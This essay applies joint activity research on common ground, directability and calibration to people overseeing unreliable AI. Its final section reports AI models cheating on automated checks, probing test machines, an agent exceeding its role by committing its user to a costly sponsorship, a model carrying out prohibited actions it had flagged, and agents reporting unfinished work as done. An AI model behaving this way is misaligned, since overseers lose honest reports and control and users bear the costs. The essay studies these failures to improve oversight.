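# What Makes an Unreliable AI a Workable Teammate, According to Joint Activity Research

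## Joint activity and what it asks of a teammate

Joint activity is work by two or more parties who intend to work together and whose actions depend on each other. Examples include conversations, relay races and surgical operations. Researchers study joint activity to learn how people coordinate and what a machine would have to do to take part. This research now has practical use for artificial intelligence (AI), because many people work with systems that are often right and sometimes wrong without warning. The overseer, who works with such a system and answers for the result, needs to catch its errors in time.

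### Two cars going home

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of two drivers to show how much people take on when they agree to do something simple together. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who knows the way and is driving to a place near his home. Alice has to know that Bob is behind her, or she may run a light and lose him. Bob has to know that she has agreed to lead. Both have to accept that whoever wants to leave the convoy will tell the other first. This is the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together, keep each other informed, and say so before dropping out.

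To keep the compact while Bob follows, Alice drives more slowly than she would like, stays behind knots of traffic, and passes up a shorter route with too many turns. Coordination cost is the time and effort people spend on working together rather than on the task itself, and it comes in several kinds.

Each driver also plans around the other. Alice brakes early for a yellow light because she expects Bob wouldn't get through, and Bob changes lanes because he expects her to turn. This planning depends on interpredictability, each party's ability to anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. Interpredictability depends largely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and use to interpret each other. For instance, Alice and Bob share the belief that he would get lost without her and that her turn signal is partly for his benefit. Common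 ground weakens during the drive, so they have to keep building, checking and repairing it, which researchers call grounding.

Directability is how well one party can change what another is doing as conditions and priorities change. If Bob flashes his headlights and Alice slows down, he has redirected her, but he can hardly redirect her if he loses sight of her car. The equivalent of keeping her car in sight is a machine's observability, which is how well a person can see what it has done, is doing and will do next in relation to the task.

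The arrangement breaks easily when the two drivers have not confirmed it with each other. Suppose a friend tells Alice that Bob will follow her, but Bob is not sure she agreed. If she heads down several side streets, he may decide she doesn't know the way and stop following, while she circles back to look for him. If he briefly takes a wrong turn, she may decide he has recognised the neighbourhood, and drive on without him.

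Klein and colleagues simplified the convoy story from artificial intelligence research on what it means for agents to act as a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) used an early version to argue that agents are not a team merely because each intends to do their part and knows that the others do too. Both drivers in that version have those intentions and behave considerately, but the convoy still breaks up because each knows that the other could privately discover that the goal is already met or out of reach. The follower may therefore take an odd turn as a sign that the leader has given up, and the leader may think a follower who pulls over with engine trouble now knows the way. The follower may even keep driving a failing car for fear that the leader will misread a stop.

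Cohen and Levesque's (1991) remedy in *Teamwork* was a stronger commitment, written in a formal logic of belief, action and time. A driver who comes to believe that the goal has been met or is impossible drops it and takes on the goal of making that fact known to both drivers. The joint commitment ends only when the drivers mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that they cannot reach it, or that the reason for it has gone. Until then, each can count on the other to speak up. Cohen and Levesque say this commitment adds overhead but lets the agents share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

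### Where the theory comes from

The term "joint activity" comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. In *Using language* (1996), Clark argued that people use language together, the way two people waltz or paddle a canoe, rather than one person encoding an idea and another decoding it. On his account, speaking and listening consist of paired actions: the speaker makes sounds and the listener attends to them, the speaker forms words and the listener identifies them, and the speaker means something and the listener understands it. None of the speaker's actions succeeds unless the listener does the matching one.

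Klein and colleagues extended this account from conversation to coordination in general. They cautioned that conversation is a poor model for work that needs split-second timing, a plan drawn up in advance or orders from a leader. So they also looked at relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football teams, and kept what applied to all of them.

A second line of work came from cognitive systems engineering, the study of people and machines working as one system. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many of these systems work adequately only because the people in them are resourceful enough to cope with machines that neither communicate nor cooperate. Yet investigators tend to blame human error when such a system fails. Christoffersen and Woods named observability and directability as the two properties designers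 have to build in from the beginning.

Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich joined the two lines in the 2005 book chapter that tells the convoy story. In 2004, they and Robert Hoffman condensed the theory into ten challenges for machines. Later researchers applied it to engineering and measurement. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) made observability, predictability and directability the design requirements for robots that work with people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses the theory as the basis for a scale of "perceived cooperativity", which is roughly a human or artificial partner's apparent ability and willingness to contribute to shared work.

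### Why parallel work does not count

Work is joint activity when the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the other does.

Clark's example for the second criterion is a piano duet. When he plays a Mozart sonata alone, he decides when to begin, how fast to go and where to play softly. When he plays a duet with his friend Michael, they make all of those decisions jointly. Clark points out that if he played his part on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with Michael, someone listening to only that part through earphones might hear no difference, even though in the duet he was adjusting every note to another player. Klein and colleagues add the reverse case, in which two musicians play the same piece in different rooms. If one slows down, the other carries on, so they aren't playing a duet, even if their recordings might line up afterwards. They are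 working in parallel, as are two researchers who each write half of a paper and join the halves at the end, or an overseer who gives an AI half of a report and pastes in whatever comes back.

One party can depend on another in this sense without being helpless alone. Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, which the parties must manage for the work to happen, from soft ones, which offer a chance to do it better. They also observe that meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person relies on a guide dog to find a safe path, but once the dog takes on that job, the person needs a way to control where it goes. Similarly, an overseer who hands a task to an AI because it is faster has a new need to direct and check the AI.

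Researchers disagree about how much the criterion of intention requires. Cohen and Levesque hold that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork, even though drivers act at the same time and the rules of the road coordinate them. Klein and colleagues see a thin Basic Compact even in traffic, because drivers count on one another to follow the rules despite having no common destination. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to signal that the usual expectations no longer hold. On this looser view, the parties can have entirely separate goals, provided they give way to each other enough for everyone to benefit. This standard is easier for a machine to meet, but it is still disputed whether any machine can make even that commitment and so deserve to be called a "teammate".

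### The four requirements

Parties who meet both criteria still have to coordinate well, and for that they need a Basic Compact, interpredictability, common ground and directability.

The parties to a joint activity continually renew the Basic Compact by acknowledging signals, showing how they have understood them and repairing misunderstandings when they notice them. They also set aside some short-term goals of their own, as Alice does with her shortcut. The agreement need not be friendly, since even two people in a furious argument are keeping a compact for as long as both want the argument to continue.

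Interpredictability requires each partner to predict the other's next move and to estimate reasonably well how long an action will take, how much skill it needs and how difficult it is. When partners share a routine, they can also learn from each other's inaction. If a colleague who would normally react to a certain fault does nothing, the fault is probably absent. The more consistently the colleague reacts to that fault, the more reliable this inference is.

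Common ground saves effort. A relay runner who calls "stick" to the next runner has no need to explain about hands and batons. In *Common ground*, a chapter of his 1996 book, Clark gives an exact definition. A proposition is common ground for a group when there is some basis, such as a scene in front of them or an agreement they have made, that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has information that the basis holds.
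2. The basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information.
3. The basis indicates to everyone that the proposition is true.

If Alice and Bob agree face to face to drive in convoy, their agreement meets all three conditions. If Bob sends the message through a friend, the second condition can fail, since he may not know whether it reached Alice. Clark adds that people can act only on their own beliefs about what they share. Two people on a beach may look at the same shell, one thinking it is a snail shell and the other a conch, and each may assume the other agrees. They discover the difference only when one says something that puzzles the other.

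Directability matters because plans change. When one partner gets into difficulty or priorities shift, the other has to be able to adjust in response. Two parties are merely working in the same space if how one does a task cannot affect the other.

Observability supports all of these. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods (2000) that shows what happens without it. A pilot programs the flight software for a landing on one runway, with altitude limits at points along the way. Air traffic control then switches the landing to the parallel runway, and the pilot enters the change. A human copilot would keep the altitude limits, since both pilots would know that they still applied. The software deletes them, and the only sign of this is that two indications disappear from the display.

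All 18 experienced pilots had the means to redirect the aircraft, but four never noticed or understood what the software had done, and another 12 noticed too late to recover before the aircraft exceeded the limits. The pilots had assumed common ground that did not exist, so they predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Ten challenges for machines

The ten challenges restate these requirements as things a machine has to do. The original list doesn't group the challenges, and several could fit under more than one requirement, but most fit mainly under one.

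| Requirement | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Enter into the agreement, including the duty to signal when it cannot do its part; help keep coordination costs down |
| Interpredictability | Act predictably and anticipate what people will do; make its status and intentions obvious; read other people's signals of status and intention |
| Directability | Accept direction; negotiate goals when the situation changes; treat plans as open to revision by the people involved |
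| Common ground | Keep an adequate model of what the other participants intend and how the work is going for them; help direct attention to what matters without flooding people with messages |

Some of the challenges conflict with one another. Klein and colleagues warn that a machine which adapts to a person's way of working becomes harder to predict, and that people may then hesitate to adapt to it. The conflict is sharper for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and making choices along the way. The freedom to choose that makes it useful in situations nobody foresaw also makes its next step hard to guess.

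### What "unreliable" means

An AI can be unreliable because its average success rate is low, or because its reliability is inconsistent, meaning that its performance varies between cases in ways the person working with it cannot easily foresee. People often confuse these two faults, but either can occur without the other. Inconsistency is usually worse for the person who has to work with the AI.

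Suppose two AI systems each read 100 invoices. The first gets all 70 printed invoices right and all 30 handwritten ones wrong. The second gets 90 right, and its 10 errors could be on any of the invoices. The overseer has time to check 30 invoices and corrects every error in the ones they check. With the first system, the overseer checks the handwritten invoices and ends up with 100 correct. With the second, the overseer checks 30 at random, catches three errors on average and misses seven. The less accurate system gives the better result, provided the overseer knows that it fails on handwriting.

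The first system offers interpredictability, meaning that its partner can tell in advance where the difficulty lies and plan the work around it. People can often guess what a colleague will find hard by asking what they would find hard themselves. Klein and colleagues note that this does not usually work with machines. An AI may handle a case that would defeat most people and then fail on one that looks trivial, so overseers cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to know where to look.

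A system can make up for scattered errors if it gives some sign of which answers to doubt. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the AI is right at that confidence, is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well a signal separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If the second invoice reader reported 90% confidence on every invoice, it would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, and the overseer would be no closer to finding the 10 errors. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

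How consistent a system seems also depends on what the person using it knows. The flight software in the simulator study followed a fixed rule and would have deleted the altitude limits every time. A pilot who did not know the rule would see only that the software sometimes kept instructions and sometimes lost them. Teaching people where a system fails can therefore make it easier to work with, even if its success rate stays the same.

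The hardest errors are those the AI has no sign of. In Levesque and colleagues' logic, a driver must speak up when she comes to believe that the goal is out of reach. Alice will therefore signal and pull over if she realises she is lost, but if she is sure of the way and mistaken, she has nothing to report. She can keep every term of the agreement and still lead Bob to the wrong part of town.

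## Why an AI's accuracy does not settle how well the team does

If Alice is confident about the route but wrong, the two drivers get home only if Bob notices the mistake. Similarly, when an AI gives a wrong answer without warning, the overseer has to catch it. The team's accuracy therefore depends on which answers the overseer accepts as well as how many the AI gets right, so a team can make more mistakes with a more accurate AI.

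### A formula for the team's accuracy

Suppose an AI answers a question, and a person either accepts the answer or rejects it and works out their own. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the person accepts, w the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts, and h the person's success rate after rejecting an answer. The team is right if the person accepts a right answer, rejects a right answer but reaches it anyway, or rejects a wrong answer and finds the right one. Adding up these chances gives:

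team accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − p)(1 − w)h

In an invented example, a person works with two AI systems. The person accepts 95% of the right answers from each and succeeds on 80% of the cases they take over. One AI is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes look so plausible that the person accepts 80% of them. The other is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are easy to spot, so the person accepts 20% of them.

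| Out of 1,000 cases | 90% AI | 80% AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers correctly | 900 | 800 |
| Person replaces a right answer with a wrong one | 9 | 8 |
| Person replaces a wrong answer with a right one | 16 | 128 |
| Team answers correctly | 907 | 920 |

The team gets 92.0% of cases right with the weaker AI and 90.7% with the stronger one. It would do better with the stronger AI, which is 90% accurate, if the person accepted fewer than about 64% of that AI's mistakes.

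The person improves the AI's results by correcting wrong answers, but worsens them by replacing right answers with wrong ones. As the AI gets more accurate, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that the person might change. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and the same person rejects all its mistakes. In 1,000 cases, they would correct 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes but replace about 10 right answers with wrong ones, so the AI would do slightly better alone.

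If the person cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, they accept both at the same rate, r. The formula then reduces to rp + (1 − r)h, a weighted average of the two parties' success rates, so the team can never do better than its better member. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses this version in a simulation where experienced nurses override the AI fairly often on simple tasks, so their own mistakes limit the team's accuracy. Once the nurses' accuracy falls to 70%, even a perfect AI can't bring the team's error rate below 10%.

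### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts right answers but not the effort of getting them. An overseer who redid all the work could catch nearly every mistake but would save no time. People can also misjudge that effort. In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model both the effort of checking and the harm of a mistake. A right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case oneself loses λ points. A rational person who trusts the AI's stated confidence accepts an answer when that confidence is at least h − λ/(1 + β), where h is the person's chance of being right when they solve the case themselves. If the person is always right, a mistake loses one point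 and the work loses half a point, the threshold is 75%. This person should accept answers with up to a one in four chance of being wrong, because solving those cases would lose at least as many points as avoiding the mistakes would gain.

Below the threshold the person ignores the AI's answer, so its accuracy there makes no difference to the team. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, to maximise the team's expected score instead of their own accuracy. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, one classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's expected score rose from 0.52 to above 0.6. On four real datasets about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, expected scores mostly rose, but the points earned from actual right and wrong decisions fell on all four. No people took part, and the calculation assumed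 a rational user. The result shows that the most accurate AI isn't necessarily the best partner, but it doesn't give a dependable way to build a better one.

The formula also uses a single value of h for all rejected answers. This cannot be right for a yes-or-no question, because rejecting a wrong "yes" automatically gives the right answer. On other questions, h may be much lower than the person's usual success rate, because the questions the AI gets wrong may also be hard for the person.

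People often overlook the overlap between an AI's information and their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on some of the same information. In comments to MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, the researcher Alex Moehring suggested training the AI to concentrate on information that the person is not already using. This might make the AI less accurate on its own but more useful to someone who can see the rest.

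### Teams usually fall short of their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could pool experiments with different scoring systems. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

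A team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, as when someone who scores 70 alone scores 80 with the help of an AI that scores 85. A company that compares its staff with and without the AI would see only the improvement.

An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, published in 2024, covered 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. It found a similar gain over people alone, 0.64, and a shortfall of 0.23 against the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, these teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the person and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Based on the formula, this may be because a strong AI makes few mistakes for the person to correct and gives many right answers that the person could change to wrong ones.

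The task also mattered. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 data showed losses when teams made decisions and gains when they created content. The 2026 shortfall makes it less likely that newer AI was closing the gap. Taken alone, the studies from 2022 and 2023 might have suggested that it was, because they showed no overall effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person and the AI working alone. Dividing the task avoids some of the difficulty of judging every answer the AI gives. People also gained more from an AI that explained its output. But the researchers tested many features for links to better results without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the features overlap across studies, so neither pattern shows cause and effect.

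The shortfall is estimated from 54 experiments, whose results varied widely. It shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers but remains statistically significant. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, with small human checks. A second AI from another developer checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, many of the experiments tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Newer models may well score higher on their own, but that wouldn't by itself make people better at telling which answers to reject.

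A team can also do poorly with a skilled partner for reasons unrelated to the partner's answers. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worked with an "AI" teammate that a human expert secretly operated. These teams did worse overall than all-human teams, although the difference was not significant on easy tasks. The all-human teams also improved more with practice.

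### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Averages across many cases cannot show what happens when the AI is wrong. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested this directly in a study published in 2025. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical cases from intensive care. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

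Each participant saw cases under four conditions, all of which displayed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. One condition had no AI help. Another added an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. A third added AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and the fourth added both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

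A loss can exceed 100% because it is measured against how well participants separated emergency from non-emergency patients without AI, not as a share of the cases they got wrong. Suppose that, unaided, they gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A misleading prediction that lowered an emergency patient's rating by three points would be a 100% loss, because that patient would get the rating normally given to non-emergency patients. A 120% loss would lower the rating by 3.6 points, to 3.4, so participants would be less worried about this patient than they normally were about a stable one.

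The annotations did little to prevent this. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and on their own they had effects similar to the prediction's but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the prediction as a solid red bar that swayed participants even when the data beside it did not support the prediction. Rayo said the bar "swept everything else away". This is consistent with the better results that Vaccaro and colleagues found with explanations, because their figure is an average over right and wrong AI output. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept a mostly correct AI can raise that average without helping anyone spot its errors.

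The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it, so h in the formula should have been high where the AI was wrong. But when one of these cases came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently misjudged the case.

The researchers conclude from further analysis that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong. They attribute this to the prediction changing how people thought about the patient, not to laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI. If so, telling overseers to try harder would not help much, and neither would their formal right to reject the AI's output.

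### Testing the person and the AI together

The nurse study used Joint Activity Testing, a method that the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory at Ohio State has developed since 2020. Researchers measure how well people and a machine perform together as cases get harder, then plot performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls this plot a Joint Performance Graph. Two tools with the same average score can have very different graphs. Performance might decline gently with one tool, but stay high and then collapse with the other.

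Rayo describes two steps as the minimum that safety-critical industries deserve:

1. Measure the performance of people and the AI together.
2. Examine a range of challenging cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it does badly.

A test can meet the first requirement and still miss the harm done when the AI is wrong. As a rough calculation, if every correct prediction improved the nurses' judgment by 60% and every misleading one worsened it by 108% (the midpoints of the reported ranges), an AI that was right more than about 64% of the time would improve the average. A hospital that looked only at the average would approve an AI that was right on 80% of cases, even though it made the nurses' judgment 108% worse on the other 20%.

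Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help researchers extrapolate from a fixed set of scenarios to cases nobody has tested. This is the most ambitious part of the method and the hardest to verify. If performance falls as cases get harder, researchers have some reason to expect trouble on even harder ones. But an AI may also fail on a case that looks easy, and it is unclear where such a case belongs on a scale of difficulty. Morey and Rayo accept that every test will miss some weaknesses, and they add that fixing each failure as it appears can introduce new ones. They therefore want tests to focus on whether people can notice and recover from failures that nobody expected.

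The nurse study is limited because nearly all its participants were students, most of them undergraduates. The researchers reply that nursing students are among those who will use such tools, that the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and that most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. They also say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The study is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for its results, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond.

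A study of practising clinicians supports the same conclusion. Kücking and colleagues, as summarised by Tajima, had 223 physicians and nurses assess wounds with AI advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, and incorrect advice significantly reduced accuracy. More experienced clinicians were more accurate overall, which suggests that experience gives some protection.

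The cases were also static records. A nurse on a ward might catch a bad prediction by going to the bedside, asking a colleague or looking again in ten minutes, but would have other patients and more interruptions. The study therefore shows that a misleading prediction can overwhelm sound judgment, but not how often this would lead to harm in a hospital.

The last objection is that Joint Activity Testing is slow and expensive. It takes planning, expertise and many participants, while a developer can run an automated test of the AI alone overnight. The researchers concede this, and they are building software and a step-by-step guide to make their method easier. But they argue that no quicker or less expensive method reliably predicts how people and an AI will do together. Their argument also has some force against official guidance. They note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls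 for human oversight but does not examine how AI affects the decisions of the people who provide it.

### How reliance changes with experience

Ten cases give people little time to learn how an AI behaves. Over longer periods, a and w change, and experience can make people better or worse at catching errors.

Complacency is a failure to monitor automation closely enough because it seems to be working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured its effects with 40 people in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant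 system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

"Constant" here described only the overall success rate. Participants in both groups still did not know which malfunction the automation would miss next, so the result does not show that an unpredictable partner is better. It is a reason for concern about an AI that fails at a steady rate with no indication of where. An AI that always fails on handwritten invoices is a different case, because the overseer knows exactly what to check.

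Parasuraman and colleagues also found that complacency disappeared when monitoring was people's only task, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. Someone who checks an AI's work between other duties is more like the participants who had other tasks and missed failures. Giving that person fewer duties might leave fewer errors uncaught than making the AI slightly more accurate.

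*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, argues that higher AI accuracy can reduce human effort. In its mathematical model, a person can either follow the AI or do the work themselves, which takes effort but always produces the right answer. The person makes no mistakes if the AI's signals carry no information, because they do all the work, or if the AI is perfect, because they can always follow it. In between, the person follows the AI when its answer seems certain enough, and so misses some of its errors. The team's accuracy therefore falls and then rises again as the AI improves. The exact shape of this curve depends on the generous assumption that people who make an effort are never wrong.

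To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so he could score the recruiters' decisions. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, an 85% accurate AI, a 75% accurate AI, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main results use the other 32.

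Recruiters with the 75% AI worked harder. They spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than the control group's average of 20, while those with the 85% AI spent about the same time as the control group. They also followed their AI on about 53% of applications, against 74% for the 85% AI. The claim that this effort led to better decisions has much weaker support:

| | No AI | 85% AI | 75% AI | Chance of so large a gap if the two AIs had equal effects |
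|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 74.4% | 75.4% | about 0.5 |
| Score weighted by the recruiter's confidence, up to 10 | 7.08 | 7.16 | 7.37 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

The recruiters with the less accurate AI were right slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the score that took their confidence into account showed a gap near the usual threshold for statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nonetheless presents the weaker AI's advantage as clear and striking, and does not mention the accuracy result.

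Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds two criticisms. First, the 85% AI would have done far better alone, because the recruiters brought its accuracy down to about 74%. On his view, they needed to intervene less often rather than stay more alert. Second, the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so the wording may have changed how hard people worked. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would hold up if the experiment were repeated, but he is more optimistic about the effects on time and effort.

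Other experiments suggest that people respond only weakly to an AI's accuracy. Tajima fitted his simulation to three experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. He estimated that a ten-point rise in the AI's accuracy increased reliance by only about two points. In one experiment, people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate and 82% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate. Because reliance changes so little, the team almost always makes fewer errors with a more accurate AI, and Tajima's simulation has no middle range where the team gets worse as accuracy rises.

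The invented example at the start assumed a much larger difference, from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 80%. Greater trust alone is unlikely to cause such a jump, but a change in the kind of mistake could, if the more accurate AI's remaining errors were fluent, plausible and hard to tell from its correct work. Buyers comparing two systems would therefore learn more from measuring how many of each system's errors their own staff catch than from a small difference in accuracy.

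### When an update breaks what people have learned

People can learn where a particular AI fails, but that knowledge is useful only while the AI keeps failing on the same kinds of cases. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she continues to trust its predictions for them.

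The researchers studied the problem with an online game in which people and an AI called Marvin sorted 150 objects as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer or use a computation that was always right. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and using the computation earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. Players could make money only by learning which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

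Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update introduced no new errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small ones. These players did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

Knowledge of an AI's old errors can reduce a player's earnings after an update. Before the update, a player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would accept the other 80% of its answers and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that all of the updated Marvin's errors fall among the objects on which this player has learned to trust it. The player still accepts 80% of the answers, but now 65% of all objects bring a gain and 15% bring a loss. Average earnings fall to 0.2 cents, less than the 1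 cent that a newcomer who knew nothing about Marvin would earn by accepting everything. In the actual game, players partly recovered because they received feedback after every object and gradually learned the new pattern. An overseer who seldom finds out which answers were wrong would take longer to recover.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They measured it for classifiers that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay loans, comparing versions trained on 200 examples with versions trained on 5,000. The larger training sets always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 76% to 40%. In the worst case, a better predictor of hospital deaths got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

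Developers can reduce the problem by changing how they penalise errors during training. The standard method penalises all errors alike, but Bansal and colleagues increased the penalty for errors on cases the old version had handled correctly. They could make updates considerably more compatible while sacrificing little accuracy, though pushing compatibility close to 100% meant giving up more of the improvement. If a developer accepts new errors, the overseer needs to know at least that the AI has changed and, if possible, in which kinds of case it has become less safe to trust.

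## What an AI must commit to, and whether it can be called a teammate

Knowing where an AI tends to fail is of little use to an overseer if the AI quietly stops doing the agreed task. The Basic Compact is meant to prevent this. Klein, Woods and their co-authors wrote in 2004 that a machine that joins the compact has to accept the joint goal and its own role, acknowledge signals, repair misunderstandings, and say when it cannot or will not do its part.

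### The duties one by one

Suppose an overseer asks an AI agent to copy a company's customer records to a new database, check that every record arrived, and leave the old database running until Friday.

To accept the joint goal, the agent has to work towards the complete, usable copy that the overseer wants. If it edits the final check so that the check passes, it has abandoned the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Stating the rules reduces it but does not stop it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 AI models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no rule against it to 8.5% with the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating. The instructions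 made four models cheat more, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

A role determines who makes which decisions. The agent in the example can choose what order to copy the records in, but it can't decide to delete the old database early. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case of an agent exceeding its role, first reported by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

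Heyneman had let the agent choose its method, but he had not agreed to this one. People seldom spell out such limits. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that someone may authorise an agent to gather information while expecting to keep control of important decisions. An agent that asks about everything doesn't solve the problem, because it hands the work back to the person who delegated it.

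An agent that acknowledges a signal should show how it has understood the signal. Klein and colleagues add that it should also show it is ready for what follows. If the overseer says halfway through the task that archived accounts should stay where they are, a reply that names the accounts the agent will skip and mentions the 200 it has already copied is better than "understood". An agent breaks its commitment if it acknowledges the signal and carries on as before. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out.

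Repair begins when one party notices that the two understand something differently. The overseer may use "archived" for closed accounts, while in the database it means any account with no activity for a year. An agent that comes across both meanings should ask which one applies before it copies anything. When the overseer corrects the agent, it also has to work out how widely the correction applies. Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback may concern a single action, a wrong idea of the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help. An agent mistakes a general correction for a local one if it fixes only the account the overseer complained about and leaves hundreds with the same fault.

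Finally, the agent must say when it is unable or unwilling to continue. If 300 records fail to copy, it has to report them, even if the rest copied correctly. If it refuses part of a task, it should identify that part instead of quietly delivering a weaker version of the whole.

### Defection without warning

Unannounced defection happens when one party stops keeping the agreement while the other believes it still holds. An agent defects this way if it drops a requirement, takes a forbidden shortcut or reports unfinished work as done. Much of the damage comes from the false belief. An overseer who thinks every record arrived will shut down the old database on Friday and lose the 300 that failed, which they could have copied by hand if they had known.

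A driver who makes an honest mistake, such as being sure of the wrong road, doesn't know there is anything to report. But an agent that defects by editing a check or skipping a record leaves traces in its history of actions, so it could give an accurate account, and the overseer could in principle compare it with that history.

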